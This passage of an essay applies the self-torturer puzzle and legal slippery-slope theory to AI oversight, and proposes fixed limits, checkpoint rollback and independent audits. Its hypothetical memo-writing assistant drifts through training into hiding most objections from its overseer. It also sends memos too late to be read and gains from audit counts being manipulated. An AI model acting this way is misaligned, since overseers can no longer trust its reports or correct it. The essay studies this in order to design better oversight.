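*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, objects that most such aims are graded rather than vague. People want less pain or a better book, not a vaguely defined "good enough." If so, standard theory may solve the puzzle. Suppose 100 turns of the dial bring 100 units of benefit and 300 units of harm, and these add up. At least one turn must then do more harm than good, and the self-torturer should refuse it. Tenenbaum and Raffman would reply that he should accept even that turn if it were the only one he was offered.

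In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) argues that the puzzle is a sorites paradox about what to do. He begins with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones, before nightfall. No single stone makes the difference between a cairn and something less, so the shepherd keeps putting off the work and never starts.

Elson then adds numbers to the example. If a cairn takes 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour and nightfall is ten hours away, the shepherd can rest for two and a half hours and must then begin. If "cairn" is vague, the latest time to begin is vague too, but it is still false that he can always wait a little longer.

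Elson supposes that at setting $x$ the self-torturer's money adds $5x$ to his well-being and his pain subtracts about $1.33^x$. The best place to stop is setting 10, where the money adds 50 and the pain subtracts about 17. The next turn adds another 5 but subtracts nearly 6 more. From setting 16 onwards, he is worse off than he was at 0.

Real preferences are less exact, so the best setting becomes a range of settings. Elson thinks the self-torturer should stop somewhere in that range. Stopping outside it is clearly too early or too late. "One more turn is always worth it" is then a tolerance principle, which is false on most theories of vagueness even though nobody can say where it fails.

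Elson concedes that he hasn't solved the version in which neighboring settings feel exactly the same. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, it is hard to see why anyone should refuse $10,000 to avoid a difference they can't feel. His argument also depends on rejecting tolerance.

Elson points out that the self-torturer should stop long before the last bearable pain. Likewise, an overseer who wants the best balance of benefits and harms may have to stop well before the last policy whose influence counts as acceptable.

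### An optimizer instead of a dial

Suppose each update to the memo-writing assistant makes it better at checking prices but also moves it up one policy, so that its memos leave out two more facts. The overseer approves each update because she values the improvement more than the two facts. After 100 updates, the assistant checks prices very well but hides every objection, and the overseer would give up all the improvements to return to policy 0.

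The settings on the self-torturer's dial don't depend on his preferences, but the updates in AI training can depend on what the overseer approves. If she checks prices closely but rarely looks for omissions, selecting for her approval will favor updates that improve the prices and hide more objections. Over time, more of the updates she sees will be ones she finds easy to accept.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also assume that the self-torturer knows what each choice will bring and fully controls where he stops. The overseer may have to judge the updates partly from the assistant's own memos. But she can usually go back to an earlier version, whereas he can't turn down the dial.

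These differences affect whether she should plan where to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational in a self-torturer who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead, since he is richer and his pain is still acceptable. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that the self-torturer should keep to the plan, because if he abandons it he can expect to slide all the way to the end. They reply that a rational person can expect to stop in time, just as people take a break to browse the web and return to work without planning exactly when. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both their account and the plan-based solutions incomplete.

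The reply to Bratman is less convincing for an organization that trains an AI system. The developer can ask for another step after every approval, a new overseer may not know why her predecessor meant to stop, and training may favor whatever makes the next approval easier. It is reasonable to fear that Bratman's prediction will hold for such a process, even if it doesn't hold for every rational person.

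### Small change tolerance

Legal scholars have studied when one decision leads to another. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision that someone may find appealing makes it materially more likely that others will later do something she opposes. Under this definition, a slope can be slippery even if other people could draw a line between the two decisions, as long as they are unlikely to do so.

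One of his mechanisms is *small change tolerance*. His example is a proposed ban on .50-caliber rifles, which few people own. Most voters wouldn't spend time on such a minor proposal. They might follow experts or institutions they usually trust, and those who disliked the ban might keep quiet to avoid seeming extreme. A series of such bans could therefore pass without anyone changing their mind about the final result, even if voters would have rejected them as a single proposal.

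Judges can behave similarly. Volokh suggests that a judge who finds several precedents close together will readily accept everything in between and be skeptical only of a decision that stands apart. A record of approvals for policies 21 through 24 could likewise make policy 25 look routine, while a jump from 21 to 40 would get a proper review. A reviewer checking 30 updates will also spend most of her time on the large ones and may not want to delay a release over two facts.

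Small steps don't always meet less resistance. According to Volokh, slippery slopes are unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and each prefer policies closer to their favorite. A measure unpopular today would then still be unpopular after a smaller one passed. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, he adds that if people oppose every tax increase, however small, it may be easier to raise a rate from 20 to 40 percent in one fight than in ten fights over two points each.

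The legal scholar Frederick Schauer was more skeptical and thought people often exaggerated the dangers of slippery slopes. According to a summary of his account on the blog The Incidental Economist, a slippery slope argument depends on the prediction that doing the right thing now will make it more likely that someone does the wrong thing later. The blog's own example is a government with the power to tax, which could take all of everyone's income but has no incentive to do so.

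Whether an approval meets Schauer's condition depends on the release process. In a rolling comparison, approving policy 26 makes it the standard for judging policy 27, and a developer who gains from higher approval has an incentive to propose policy 27. If the overseer compares every version with policy 0 and the assistant's score doesn't depend on her approval, allowing policy 5 may not make policy 60 more likely.

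*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats slippery slopes in law and policy mainly as slopes of arguments, because people usually have to justify what they do. An overseer gives such a justification when she approves a version of an AI system because it resembles the last one. One answer is to draw a line, but *Living on a Slippery Slope* warns that people who can answer the logical argument may still slide for psychological, social or political reasons.

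### Legal lines

Legislators often draw lines where nothing important changes. A car traveling at 51 km/h has only about 4 percent more kinetic energy than the same car at 50, and nobody becomes fit to buy alcohol overnight. There are still good reasons to have a speed limit, a drinking age or a voting age, even though the exact number is arbitrary.

With an exact speed limit, drivers know in advance what they may do, and different police officers can reach the same verdict. Without one, the police would have to argue about whether each driver's speed was dangerous. Drivers could also defend every small increase by comparing it with the speed of the car in front.

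A fixed speed limit sometimes forbids driving that may be harmless, such as going 55 on an empty road at four in the morning, and allows driving that is dangerous, such as going 45 past a school in thick fog. Many countries reduce these problems by setting higher fines for larger violations and by making careless driving an offense at any speed.

A limit also loses much of its value if officials keep making small exceptions. If the police ignore speeds up to 55, drivers will start to treat 55 as the limit, and 56 will seem as harmless as 51 did.

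### A line at 25

Suppose that before training begins, the overseer and the developer agree that no version of the memo-writing assistant may omit more than 25 percent of the contrary evidence it knows (50 facts out of 200). Any exception requires a full new assessment. If a version exceeds the limit without one, the developer must return to an earlier checkpoint.

Because the audit can be off by up to four percentage points, a reading of 25 means the true figure is at most 29, which is still clearly acceptable. A line at 24 would have worked about as well. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has suggested that the self-torturer choose a stopping point at random from a range that is safe but has vague boundaries. The overseer could do the same, which would make clear that nobody is claiming a moral difference between 25 and 26.

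The overseer should set the line before anyone has a particular update to defend. A firm line may also make her more willing to approve harmless updates. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where people reject a good proposal because they fear what it might lead to. He suggests that firm constitutional rights can reduce the problem by ruling out the feared result. With a line at 25, the overseer can approve policy 12 without worrying that she has taken a step towards policy 100.

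An exception is allowed only if people who didn't approve the earlier versions find the new one clearly acceptable by the written standard and its sample memos. It covers only that version and doesn't move the line.

Deducting points for each assessment discourages small requests. Suppose an assessment deducts ten points from the developer's gain and each step along the series adds one. He won't ask to go from 25 to 26 for that alone, though he might if the new version also had an improvement worth 20 points. Splitting one request into five would raise the total deduction from 10 points to 50. Under small change tolerance, by contrast, splitting a change makes it more likely to be accepted.

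Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes what the developer gained by crossing the line. Suppose audits find the assistant at policy 18 in March, 22 in April and 27 in May, with only the last over the line. If the developer only had to stop at 27, he would keep the extra approval that the assistant's omissions bring. The rule requires him to restore the April version.

They need to agree on this in advance, because by May people may rely on the new version's other improvements, and a difference of five policies will seem too small to justify going back. If the May version also fixed a serious security fault, the developer would have to add that fix to the April version or suspend the assistant until he had. He can do this quickly only if he has kept the old checkpoint, its instructions and its software in working order, and has practiced restoring them.

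Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo everything. If he resumes training with the same score, the assistant could be over the line again within a month, so he has to change the score first. The plans the overseer approved in May also stay approved until somebody reviews them with the missing objections.

### Arguments against the line

The developer may say that policy 26 is hardly different from policy 25. The overseer can agree and still refuse, because the same argument would apply to policy 27 and every policy after it. If the developer says that consistency requires her to approve policy 26 too, she can answer that she approved policy 25 because it was within the limit.

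He may instead ask her to move the line to 26. If his only reason is that one step makes no difference, the same reason would support moving it down to 24. New evidence would be a better reason, such as a finding that overseers who later read all the missing objections almost never changed their decisions. She could consider such evidence once a year, when no update is waiting for approval, and compare every proposed line with the original 25, so that the limit itself doesn't drift.

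The developer and the auditor should agree on how to count facts when they set the line, and the auditor should apply that method without the developer's help. Otherwise, a memo could pass because of how its facts were counted. Suppose a memo leaves out 60 of the 200 facts, or 30 percent. If the developer persuades the auditor to combine those 60 facts into 20 broader ones, the memo leaves out only 20 of 160, or 12.5 percent, and passes.

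The line also places no limit on forms of influence that it doesn't measure. Training could favor an assistant that reports every objection but sends the memo ten minutes before the deadline, too late for the overseer to read it.

She should therefore keep the right to reject a version that is under the line, much as the police can stop a careless driver who is within the speed limit. But she doesn't have to use that right. If the memos arrive one minute later with each release, she may tolerate every delay, because she has no fixed limit for lateness.
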